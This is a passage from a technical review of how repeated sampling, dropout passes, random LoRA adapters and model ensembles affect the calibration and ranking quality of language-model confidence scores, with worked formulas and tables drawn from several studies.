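In a second experiment, Chen kept the trained model and changed the width of its weight distribution. The variance of weight j is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\omega_j) = \frac{1}{T\lambda\,(h_j + \delta)},$$

where λ is a constant set before training, h_j measures how sharply the training loss curves as that weight changes, and δ is a regularisation setting, zero in these runs. Weights that the loss is sensitive to therefore vary less. T is 1 during training, and Chen changed it only at test time. Chen calls it a temperature, but it works the opposite way round from the temperature used for sampling words. A higher T means less randomness, and an infinite T returns the means.

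Raising T made the model slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Lowering it a little improved calibration but slightly reduced accuracy. Lowering it too far made both sharply worse.

Chen suggests that more draws might reduce the instability at low T, and they would reduce the part that comes from sampling error. But if the weights vary so much that most draws produce a damaged network, the average converges to the mean prediction of mostly damaged networks.

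### Dropout passes over a fixed answer

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) used dropout only after the answers had been written, so it couldn't affect accuracy. Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters first wrote out solutions to school maths problems with dropout off. The team then ran each solution through the model several more times with dropout on, and each pass produced new probabilities for the tokens of the final answer.

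They measured how much the passes disagreed about each answer token with a quantity called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement:

$$\text{BALD} = H(\bar p_n) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

H is the entropy. The first term, called the predictive entropy, is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and the second is the average entropy of the individual passes. Suppose one pass gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "8", and another gives the reverse. Each pass has an entropy of 0.33, the averaged probabilities have an entropy of 0.69, and BALD is 0.37. The confidence is 1 − BALD, or 0.63 here, with negative values set to zero. If the answer has several tokens, the confidence is averaged over them.

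For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the average entropy of the single passes stayed roughly constant as the number of passes increased, while the predictive entropy rose and levelled off after about five passes. This is close to what theory predicts. When passes differ only slightly, the expected BALD (predictive entropy minus average entropy) from n passes is about 1 − 1/n of its limit, or 80% with five.

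With one pass, the two terms are equal, so BALD is zero and every answer gets a confidence of 1. The ECE is then the share of wrong answers. The next table compares this one-pass ECE, calculated from the models' accuracy, with the ECE that Ma and colleagues measured with several passes. GSM-Hard and SVAMP are two more collections of maths word problems, and the models were least accurate on GSM-Hard.

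| Model | GSM8K, one pass | GSM8K, several | GSM-Hard, one pass | GSM-Hard, several | SVAMP, one pass | SVAMP, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.149 | 0.650 | 0.152 | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.225 | 0.108 | 0.742 | 0.078 | 0.180 | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.680 | 0.102 | 0.272 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.190 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
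| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.299 | 0.188 | 0.057 | 0.061 |

ECE was lower with several passes than with one in 13 of the 15 cases. It rose very slightly in the other two, where the 95% intervals for the measured values include the one-pass values. The largest falls were on GSM-Hard, where a confidence of 1 is furthest from the model's actual accuracy.

Complete confidence in every answer is an easy baseline to beat. Ma and colleagues also tested scores that need no extra passes, such as the average probability of all the tokens in the written solution. One of these had the lowest ECE in eight of the 15 cases. The dropout score was best in six, including all five on GSM-Hard. In the remaining case, the best score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true.

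### Why more passes cannot repair a badly chosen dropout rate

The results in that table depend on a dropout rate chosen for each model and question set. Ma and colleagues tried three rates on 100 labelled questions and kept the best. Their ECE on those questions varied widely:

| Model and questions | Dropout 0.10 | Dropout 0.15 | Dropout 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.159 | 0.510 | 0.576 |
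| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 0.308 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.098 | 0.464 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSM-Hard | 0.155 | 0.198 | 0.294 |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 94% of the GSM8K test questions correctly. If its accuracy on the 100 questions was similar, nearly all of the ECE of 0.464 at a rate of 0.15 came from underconfidence, because overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers. With a single pass, the ECE would have been about 0.06. The extra passes therefore made calibration several times worse without changing any answers. This conclusion would be wrong only if the model got almost half of the 100 questions wrong.

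Running more passes would not have helped. Mattei and Garreau's argument about leaving out one prediction at a time also applies to this score, so its expected value never rises as passes are added. When the dropout rate is too high, confidence is already too low, and extra passes cannot raise it. When the rate is too low, the passes agree too closely, and confidence levels off above the accuracy.

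Four of the five models needed a higher rate on GSM-Hard than on the other two sets. A higher rate lowers confidence generally, which suits questions that a model often gets wrong. Choosing the rate on labelled questions therefore has much the same effect as fitting a temperature, and some of the good calibration in the earlier table comes from that fitting. The chosen rate also transfers badly between datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 was the best rate on GSM-Hard and the worst on GSM8K.

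### Dropout can also cost accuracy

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) ran 100 dropout passes through each of 19 small language models, which had between 4 million and 355 million parameters. In one task, the models judged whether an answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage was right. In the other, they judged whether a sentence was the right continuation of an everyday scene. Each task had 100 test items, and guessing would get about half of them right.

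The experiment's reported accuracy is the mean over 100 separately scored passes. It therefore estimates the accuracy of a single random pass, and the experiment has no result for predictions averaged over 100 passes.

At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. DeBERTa-v3-base's accuracy fell from 0.800 to 0.700. A version of RoBERTa already trained for reading comprehension fell the most, from 0.735 to 0.497, which is no better than guessing. The standard deviation of its accuracy between passes was 0.031, close to the 0.035 that tossing a coin for each of the 200 items would give.

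This collapse is surprising because 0.1 is a typical dropout rate during training, so a model should tolerate it. The settings also appear not to have worked as intended for every model. ALBERT's accuracy varied from pass to pass even with dropout nominally off, so some randomness must have remained.

Higher rates did more damage, but only on one task. These are averages over all 19 models:

| Dropout rate | Wikipedia answers | Everyday scenes |
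|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

Caiado and Hahsler conclude that reasoning holds up better under dropout than memory does. A simpler explanation is that the models could hardly do the reasoning task even with dropout off. Their average accuracy was then 0.508, so it had little room to fall.

A majority vote over the passes might recover some of the lost accuracy. If each pass has a 70% chance of getting each question right, the average accuracy is 0.7, and a vote over many passes would get nearly all the questions right. The average is also 0.7 if every pass gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, in which case a vote changes nothing.

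### Random adapters

Dropout removes units at random, whether or not the training data gave any reason to doubt them. Several newer methods instead learn how much the small LoRA matrices should vary. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates each of the two matrices from its own smaller random matrix, and fits the distribution of that smaller matrix during training. Each pass draws new random matrices and so applies a slightly different update to the model.

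All three scores were better with two draws than with one when the model predicted the next token in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Log loss fell from 1.71 to 1.66, the Brier score from 0.51 to 0.48 and ECE from 0.0151 to 0.0141. Ordinary LoRA, which has no randomness, had an ECE of 0.0148, so it was slightly better calibrated than the one-draw version. The differences in ECE are small, and the number of draws may not be their only cause, because the training procedure also averages over draws.

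Their other comparisons change the method and the number of passes at the same time. BLoB is an earlier method that also learns a distribution over LoRA weights. The table gives the ECE of Llama-2-7B on six sets of commonsense and reading questions.

| Question set | Ordinary LoRA | Dropout | BLoB, 10 draws | Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 0.308 | 0.295 | 0.094 | 0.049 |
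| WinoGrande-M | 0.249 | 0.235 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.256 | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.021 |

The standard deviation across three training seeds was between 0.001 and 0.019 for the last two columns. BLoB, which used more than twice as many draws, was clearly better on three sets, but Bayesian-LoRA was better on WinoGrande-S. On competition mathematics with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 0.058 with four draws, and BLoB had an ECE of 0.084 with ten. These results don't isolate the effect of n, but they do suggest that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, since dropout did almost nothing for the same model.

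Lin and colleagues also trained a version of their method in which the weights could barely vary. On OpenBookQA, its ECE was 0.098, the same as ordinary LoRA's, while the full method had 0.057. This supports the view that extra passes add almost no information when every draw gives nearly the same weights.

Another approach is to train several adapters separately and average their predictions. Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, and log loss on the test questions generally improved as they added adapters. Mattei and Garreau's theorem guarantees such an improvement on average for independently trained adapters, so the improvement is not evidence of better calibration.

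Dold and colleagues also joined the adapters by curves through the space of possible weights and averaged predictions from points along each curve. They first weighted each point by how well it fitted the training data, as a textbook Bayesian calculation would. The predictions became overconfident and performed no better than a single adapter's, whereas weighting the points equally worked better.

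Unequal weights reduce the number of passes that really count. For independent passes with weights w_i that sum to one, the variance of the average is the same as that of a plain average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

passes. If one of 20 passes gets 97% of the weight and the others share the rest, this effective number is 1.06.

### Averaging separately trained language models

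Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, averaged whole models instead of adapters. In several of the families they studied, the members of an ensemble have the same design and training data and differ only in their random seed. The team measured the spread, which is the amount by which averaging lowers the log loss below that of a typical member. They model it as

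$$\text{spread} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\, c\, W^{-\gamma},$$

where n is the number of models averaged, W is the number of parameters in each, and c and γ are constants fitted to each family. Two models then give half of the possible gain and three give two thirds. The factor 1 − 1/n is the same one that governs the drift towards underconfidence in Rahaman and Thiery's formula.

For the public model families, γ was between 0.118 and 0.200, so models with ten times as many parameters disagree 24% to 37% less. The error that averaging can't remove shrank even faster, so averaging removes a larger share of the error in larger models. But a single larger model usually had a lower loss than two or three averaged models with the same total number of parameters.

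Models that share part of their training disagree much less than independently trained models. In experiments with small models that predict text one character at a time, two copies that separated halfway through training had about 63% less spread than fully independent models. Pairs of LoRA adapters trained on a shared late checkpoint had only a quarter to a half of the spread of fully trained copies from the same checkpoint. Combining this result with the fitted law suggests that adapter pairs have roughly 8% to 15% of the spread between independent models. Adapter ensembles therefore have much less disagreement to average out than the deep ensembles in the image experiments.

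Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report log loss and not ECE, but their equations have a consequence for calibration. A fully calibrated model has an average log loss equal to the average entropy of its predictions. Averaging probabilities lowers the loss by the spread and raises the entropy by BALD, so

$$\text{loss} - \text{entropy} = (\bar L - \bar H) - (\text{spread} + \text{BALD}),$$

where L̄ and H̄ are the average loss and entropy of the individual models. If they are calibrated, the first bracket is zero and the result is negative. The averaged model then predicts better than its own probabilities imply, which is underconfidence.

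This applies to real language models because the 45 public checkpoints tested were close to calibrated. Recalibrating them lowered their log loss by less than 0.34%. The average of such models' next-token probabilities should therefore be slightly underconfident, and increasingly so as more models are added. The effect should be small where the models largely agree.

### Do the results from image models carry over?

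The table lists the comparisons that changed the number of passes but kept the same method. Where two values appear, the first is for the smaller number of passes.

| Study | Model | Task | Passes | Accuracy | ECE | Spread across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Audio questions | 1 with mean weights, 8 random | 0.810, 0.810 | 0.112, 0.095 | Mean of 10 seeds, no spread given |
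| Lin and colleagues | Bayesian-LoRA model | WikiText-2 | 1, 2 | Not given | 0.0151, 0.0141 | Not given |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard, best dropout rate | 1, several | 0.350, 0.350 | 0.650, 0.152 | Not given |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K, best dropout rate | 1, several | 0.938, 0.938 | 0.062, 0.061 | Not given |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K, dropout rate 0.15 | 1, several | About 0.94 for both | About 0.06, 0.464 | Not given |

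Only the last row shows a large increase. As in Gardoș's image sweep, extra passes lowered confidence that was already too low, without improving the answers. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the last row's confidence score comes from disagreement between passes, while Gardoș's comes from averaged probabilities.

The theory behind the image results covers any averaged probabilities, including a language model's, but the starting calibration differs. Fine-tuning on small datasets tends to leave language models very overconfident, with an ECE of up to 0.308 for ordinary LoRA, and random adapters seem to change the probabilities only moderately. Extra passes can therefore remove a lot of overconfidence before they worsen calibration. The next-token probabilities of base models are already close to calibrated, so the same procedure could improve a fine-tuned model's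 calibration but worsen that of its base model.

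## What happens when more answers are generated and compared?

A single sampled answer always has a vote share of 1, so a model that answers once appears certain every time, and its ECE equals its error rate. Generating more answers lowers the vote share, which usually improves calibration at first. But voting can also change the winning answer, and therefore the accuracy. If accuracy rises above the falling vote share, the model becomes underconfident, and further samples make calibration worse. Votes can't be underconfident from the start, but dropout passes can, as in Gardoș's image tests.

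### Voting on questions with two answers

Suppose every question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. As in the earlier example with dropout passes, a majority of three is then right with probability 0.648. The vote is unanimous 28% of the time and splits two to one otherwise, so the mean vote share is 0.28 + 0.72 × 2/3 = 0.76. The same calculation for other odd sample counts, with a separate bin for each possible vote share, gives:

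| Samples n | Accuracy | Mean vote share | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.112 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.702 | 0.020 | 0.208 |
| 7 | 0.710 | 0.675 | 0.039 | 0.194 |
| 15 | 0.787 | 0.633 | 0.154 | 0.176 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.617 | 0.230 | 0.170 |
| Sampling limit | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.160 |

The confidence estimate changes from overconfident to underconfident between five and seven samples. With unlimited samples, the majority answer is always right but its vote share is only 0.6, so the ECE is 0.4, the same as with one sample.

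The vote share estimates how often a single sample gives the winning answer, and the majority of many samples is more reliable than a single sample. If the winner leads by d votes, Bayes' rule gives its chance of being right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{lead of } d) = \frac{1}{1 + (0.4/0.6)^d}$$

A lead of three votes gives a confidence of 0.77 and a lead of 20 gives 0.9997, regardless of the total number of votes. Confidence should therefore be 0.77 for a vote of five to two, a little above the vote share of 0.71, and close to 1 for a vote of 60 to 40, even though the vote share is 0.6.

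This formula works only if samples favour the right answer on every question. Suppose instead that on half of the questions each sample is right with probability 0.4. The votes look the same as before, but a 60–40 split is now equally likely to favour the right answer or the wrong one. A large lead is therefore no longer evidence of a right answer, and accuracy stays at 0.5 for every odd n, as it did with dropout passes.

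The next table compares this half-and-half mixture with one where 60% of the questions have the 0.6 chance and 40% have the 0.4 chance. The mean vote shares are the same as in the first table.

| Samples n | Accuracy, half and half | ECE, half and half | Accuracy, 60–40 mixture | ECE, 60–40 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.260 | 0.530 | 0.230 |
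| 5 | 0.500 | 0.202 | 0.537 | 0.166 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.542 | 0.133 |
| 15 | 0.500 | 0.133 | 0.557 | 0.076 |
| Sampling limit | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.000 |

In the half-and-half mixture, overconfidence shrinks with every increase in n but never disappears. In the 60–40 mixture, it shrinks to nothing. What separates the three cases is how often the model's most likely answer is right:

$$\text{overconfidence in the limit} = E[\text{probability of the most likely answer}] - P(\text{the most likely answer is right})$$

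The first term depends only on the model's answers, so a user can estimate it by sampling. Estimating the second term also requires questions whose correct answers are known.

### Why accuracy levels off

Real questions vary more than this. Let q be the chance that a sample is right, and suppose that q varies across questions with density 2q, so that high values are more common than low ones. With two possible answers, the probability of getting k right votes out of n is then 2(k + 1)/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Adding this up over every k above n/2 gives, for odd n,

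$$\text{accuracy}_n = \frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4(n+2)}, \qquad \text{mean vote share}_n = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4n}.$$

Accuracy and confidence approach the same value from opposite sides:

| Samples n | Accuracy | Mean vote share | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.833 | 0.133 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.800 | 0.086 | 0.200 |
| 15 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.031 | 0.178 |
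| 25 | 0.741 | 0.760 | 0.019 | 0.173 |
| Sampling limit | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.167 |

In this case, with unlimited samples, the model's answer frequencies would be perfectly calibrated. Questions that the model answers correctly with probability 0.8 are four times as common as those it answers correctly with probability 0.2, so when it gives the same answer in 80% of samples, that answer is right for 80% of such questions. Drawing more samples then improves both accuracy and calibration, as it does for a reliable weather ensemble.

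Accuracy levels off because a few samples settle the vote on most questions. If q, the chance that a single sample is correct, is 0.95, three samples give the right majority more than 99% of the time. Later samples matter mainly on questions where q is close to 0.5, and they make the vote worse on those where q is just below 0.5. These losses cancel most of the gains. The remaining gain depends on how many more questions have q just above 0.5 than just below it, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples.

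In this example, five samples achieve 57% of the possible gain in accuracy, and 15 achieve 82%. The ECE improves faster, falling by 74% with five samples and 91% with 15. An accuracy curve may therefore flatten because nearly all the votes are settled, or because gains and losses cancel, as in the half-and-half mixture. In either case, the flat part of the curve doesn't show how the vote share behaves.

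For this particular spread of questions, Laplace's rule of succession also corrects the overconfidence that remains at finite n. The rule adds one imaginary vote for each answer, so a winner with k of n votes has a true chance of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being right. With seven votes out of ten, the confidence should be 0.67 instead of 0.70. This corrects for the small sample and would not help a model whose most likely answers are wrong too often.

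### The Brier score on reasoning tasks

The experiments on voting and calibration mostly used older models. Lyu and colleagues varied the number of answers they sampled from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model released in 2023, which wrote out its reasoning before each answer. On four sets of questions, the Brier score dropped sharply over the first few samples and usually levelled off after 15 to 20. They recommend three to five samples when the budget is tight, because even that many gave much more reliable confidence estimates than one.

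With two possible answers, the formula that Ferro and colleagues derived for weather ensembles predicts this curve. It covers only an option chosen in advance, but here the winner always gets the same score as the right answer would. With k right votes, a right majority scores (k/n − 1)² and a wrong one scores (1 − k/n)², which is equal. The expected score on a question is therefore

$$E[BS_n] = (1-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}.$$

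Only the second term depends on n. Compared with one sample, three samples reduce it by two thirds, five by 80%, 15 by 93% and 20 by 95%. These proportions are the same for every question because they don't depend on q, and they match the early drop and the plateau that Lyu and colleagues saw.

With more than two answers the formula is no longer exact, but voting still can't do worse than a single sample on average. If the winning answer has share s of n votes, voting reports it with confidence s. One answer drawn at random from those votes has a confidence of 1, so its expected Brier score is the fraction of wrong votes. If the winner is right, that fraction is 1 − s and voting scores (1 − s)², which is no larger. If the winner is wrong, the fraction is at least s and voting scores s², which is again no larger.

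The early drop would therefore appear for any model, even if its vote shares don't end up close to its accuracy. In the first example of this section, the Brier score improves from 0.208 to 0.170 between 5 and 25 samples, while the ECE rises from 0.020 to 0.230. Lyu and colleagues interpret the falling Brier score as better calibration. They may be right about their data, but the Brier score would also have fallen if calibration had started to worsen after the first few samples.

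The score improved with more samples on three of the four sets. The exception was SayCan, in which the model turns requests to a kitchen robot into a list of actions. In the published version of the paper, Lyu and colleagues suggest that SayCan may differ because it is easy. The formula supports this explanation, because extra samples can improve the score by at most q(1 − q), which is close to zero when nearly every sample is right. If q is 0.95 on every question, unlimited sampling improves the Brier score by only 0.0475.

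SayCan also has only 103 test questions, so the score moves by about 0.01 when one confident answer changes from right to wrong. Lyu and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from having so few questions.

### Three confidence scores from the same votes

The shape of the curve also depends on how the votes become a confidence score. Lyu and colleagues compared the vote share with two alternatives. One is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. The other is based on entropy:

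$$\text{entropy score} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i \hat p_i \ln \hat p_i}{\ln K}$$

K is the number of different answers in the sample. If all the votes agree, the entropy score is 1. Seven votes for Jupiter, two for Saturn and one for Earth give a vote share of 0.70, a gap of 0.50 and an entropy score of 0.27.

Only the vote share is guaranteed to do no worse than a single sample. Suppose nine of ten answers are right. The vote share is 0.9, with a Brier score of 0.01. The entropy score is 0.53, with a Brier score of 0.22, which is worse than the average of 0.10 for single answers drawn from the same ten. On easy questions, one wrong answer can therefore make the entropy score much too low.

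Extra samples can also move the entropy score in the wrong direction. When ten votes split evenly between two answers, the score is zero. If an eleventh sample produces a third answer, the score rises to 0.15, which makes the model appear more confident. The score rises because the number of distinct answers (K) goes from two to three, and the rare third answer makes the distribution less even.

In the main experiments, which used 40 samples, the vote share gave the best Brier scores for Codex, an OpenAI code model, and for nearly all the open models. For GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the other two scores were better or about equal:

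| Model | Vote share | Gap between top two | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 |

Lyu and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains the difference, since the two chat models had it and Codex did not. If this training makes a model repeat its answers more often than their accuracy warrants, a score that gives lower confidence will be better calibrated. The later version of the paper tests this on Olmo-7B, an open model available with and without such training. Adding preference training to the instruction-tuned model left calibration unchanged or made it worse, depending on the prompt.

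Forty samples are well past the plateau, so most of the remaining calibration error would persist even with more samples. GPT-4's ECE with the vote share was 0.064 on maths word problems but 0.454 on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. The entropy score, which tends to give lower confidence for the same votes, had an ECE of 0.387 on those puzzles. This suggests the vote share was too high because the model kept repeating wrong answers.

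### Calibration on short factual questions

Lamb and colleagues ran a more direct test by measuring calibration error. They sampled between five and 25 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They grouped the answers by meaning and used several confidence measures, including the share of answers in each group. Calibration error fell as they added samples, with smaller gains beyond about ten, while AUROC hardly changed.

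An overconfident model should show this pattern, because small samples inflate the vote share and reducing that inflation brings confidence closer to accuracy. In the example with density 2q, the ECE falls by 0.040 between five and ten samples, but by only 0.026 between ten and 25. Lamb and colleagues found that the models they tested were poorly calibrated on Natural Questions before any adjustment, which left a lot of room for improvement. Their sweep starts at five samples, so it omits the steepest part of the curve.

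Choosing the word-sampling temperature that minimised log loss on held-out questions, instead of using the customary 0.5 or 1.0, could further improve calibration at every sample count. Changing the temperature changes the value that an answer's vote share converges to, while drawing more samples only brings the share closer to that value.

Temperature also had a large effect on ranking. When Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct generated ten answers per question, the AUROC of semantic entropy on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, was 0.569 at a temperature of 1.0, 0.666 at 0.5 and 0.780 at the fitted temperature. On Natural Questions, the values were 0.693, 0.749 and 0.769, respectively. Temperature seems to matter more for ranking than increasing the number of answers from five to 25, though the comparison is loose because the sweep over sample counts used a different model.

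Some of their confidence measures also include the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers, and these can depend on n in unexpected ways. One, which they call Bayesian semantic confidence, scores a group C by its share of the answers multiplied by the probability of every answer in it:

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{|C|}{n}\prod_{y \in C} p(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

The exponent corrects for the number of tokens |y| in each answer. Because each factor is below 1, a group's score shrinks as the group gains answers. Suppose 70% of the answers are Jupiter, 30% are Saturn, and every corrected probability is 0.9. If the two scores are rescaled to sum to one, Jupiter's confidence is 0.60 with ten answers, 0.50 with 20 and 0.03 with 100. With enough samples, the less common answer gets the higher score. Lamb and colleagues report that choosing answers by this measure lowered accuracy on Natural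 Questions, though they don't attribute the drop to the sample count.

### How soon the ranking settles

Several studies varied the sample count but measured only AUROC. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studied programs written by five OpenAI and Google models. For each of 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, a model wrote one program using the most likely token at each step, then up to ten more at a temperature of 1.0. Another language model judged which programs would behave the same way. The team measured how well the amount of agreement among the programs predicted whether the original was right.

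AUROC rose steeply up to four samples on the Python problems. With five samples, it was within 0.01 to 0.02 of its ten-sample value for most models. The results on the 270 SQL problems were noisier, and the simplest agreement score was still improving at ten samples for some models. The program being assessed was always the original one, so changes in accuracy did not affect these curves.

An artificial example reproduces this early plateau. Suppose a model always gives the right answer on half of the questions, and the rest are the half-and-half mixture from earlier. Accuracy is then 0.75 at every odd n.

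| Samples n | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 0.804 | 0.101 |
| 7 | 0.823 | 0.087 |
| 15 | 0.833 | 0.066 |
| Sampling limit | 0.833 | 0.050 |

One differing answer is enough to rank an uncertain question below a settled one, and a few samples usually produce one. How far the vote share then falls doesn't affect that ranking. Between seven samples and the limit, AUROC rises by only 0.01, while ECE falls by more than 40%.

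More samples also can't make up for a poor method of comparing the answers. When Bouchard and colleagues grouped programs with a standard language-inference model, the model put nearly all of them in one group, even when they behaved differently. With ten samples, the AUROC of the resulting entropy on Python was between 0.50 and 0.53 for four of the five models, hardly better than chance. Grouping the same programs by behaviour raised the AUROC for those four models to about 0.86.

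### The same ranking with different confidence

Because AUROC ignores the size of the confidences, scores with the same AUROC can have very different calibration errors. Bouchard and colleagues turned the same comparisons into several scores. The equivalence rate is the fraction of the n samples that behave like the original program. The entropy score uses the groups formed by all n + 1 programs, and divides their entropy H by its largest possible value. The group score counts the groups, K:

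$$\text{entropy score} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln(n+1)}, \qquad \text{group score} = \frac{n+1-K}{n}$$

They also tried CodeBLEU, which measures how similar the programs are in wording and structure. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which solved 91% of the Python problems, had these results with ten samples:

| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence rate | 0.826 | 0.200 | 0.151 |
| Entropy score | 0.829 | 0.152 | 0.104 |
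| Group score | 0.826 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| CodeBLEU similarity | 0.813 | 0.468 | 0.294 |

The equivalence rate and the group score have the same AUROC, but the equivalence rate's ECE is two and a half times as high. Since 9% of the programs were wrong, overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of any ECE in the table, so at least 0.11 of the equivalence rate's ECE came from underconfidence. The judge may have caused some of this underconfidence, because it wrongly labeled up to 10% of this model's equivalent Python programs as different in a check against their actual outputs.

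The entropy and group scores looked better partly because the team used ten samples. Suppose a model writes programs of two kinds, equally often. The table gives the confidence that each score assigns when the programs split as evenly as possible:

| Samples n | Equivalence rate | Entropy score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 10 | about 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 100 | about 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
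| 1,000 | about 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

As samples are added, the vote share falls but these two scores rise. Their denominators grow while the number of groups stays at two. Both scores therefore approach 1, which indicates certainty, for any model with a limited range of answers, including one that is right half the time.

Bouchard and colleagues recommend five samples as a good compromise because AUROC has nearly levelled off by then, but they report calibration only for ten. Going from ten samples to five would lower the group score on an evenly split question from 0.90 to 0.80 while hardly changing the ranking. Whether that improves calibration depends on how often such programs are right, which the AUROC curve does not show.

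The same problem affects scores with no natural scale. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, developed one for models that also accept images, sound or video. It combines how widely the answers spread in meaning with how improbable the model considered them:

$$V = \frac{1}{2n}\ln\det\big(\Phi\Phi^{\top} + \epsilon I\big) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Each row of Φ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents one answer's meaning, and p_i is the probability the model gave to that answer. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and ε is a small number that keeps the determinant above zero. The determinant is large when the embeddings point in many directions and small when they nearly coincide.

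The second term is an ordinary average, so its expected value is the same at any n, but the first term can change with n even when the mixture of answers stays the same. Suppose half of the answers share one embedding, the other half share another at right angles to it, and ε is 0.001. The first term is then −1.55 with four answers, −2.60 with ten and −3.25 with 50.

Lau and colleagues rescale V so that the lowest value on a set of questions becomes zero and the highest becomes one. This needs no marked answers, and they report better AUROC and ECE than with competing measures, even with few samples. But the rescaling has to be redone whenever n changes, and a single question with an extreme V can shift the confidence on all the others.

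### Samples used as training labels

Sampling can also be done before a model is deployed. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each training question and measured how often each occurred. They used answers graded for correctness to convert these frequencies into probabilities, which they divided into five equal ranges labeled from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They then fine-tuned the model to state the matching label after its answer, so a user needs only one generation per question.

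In a test on SQuAD, AUROC was noticeably lower when too few samples were used to estimate the frequencies, and adding more samples brought diminishing gains. The study used 1,000 samples per question for small models and 100 for two larger ones. These counts are far higher than the five or ten in the other studies, but this sampling is done only once, during training. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had an AUROC of 0.784 with one generation, compared with 0.601 for semantic clustering with 20 samples per question at the time of use.

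Hager and colleagues did not report ECE, because the five labels have no obvious numerical values. When they trained on the raw frequencies instead of converting them to probabilities, the AUROC on SocialIQA fell from 0.784 to 0.680. This drop is surprising at first, because the conversion method, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of two frequencies.

The five labels may explain this. If the model gives one answer 85% and another 95% of the time, both raw frequencies fall in the top range, so the model learns to state "very high confidence" for both. If answers with those frequencies are right 50% and 70% of the time, converting the frequencies to accuracies gives the labels "medium" and "high", and the model can learn the difference.

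## Why do repeated samples stay confident in the same wrong answer?

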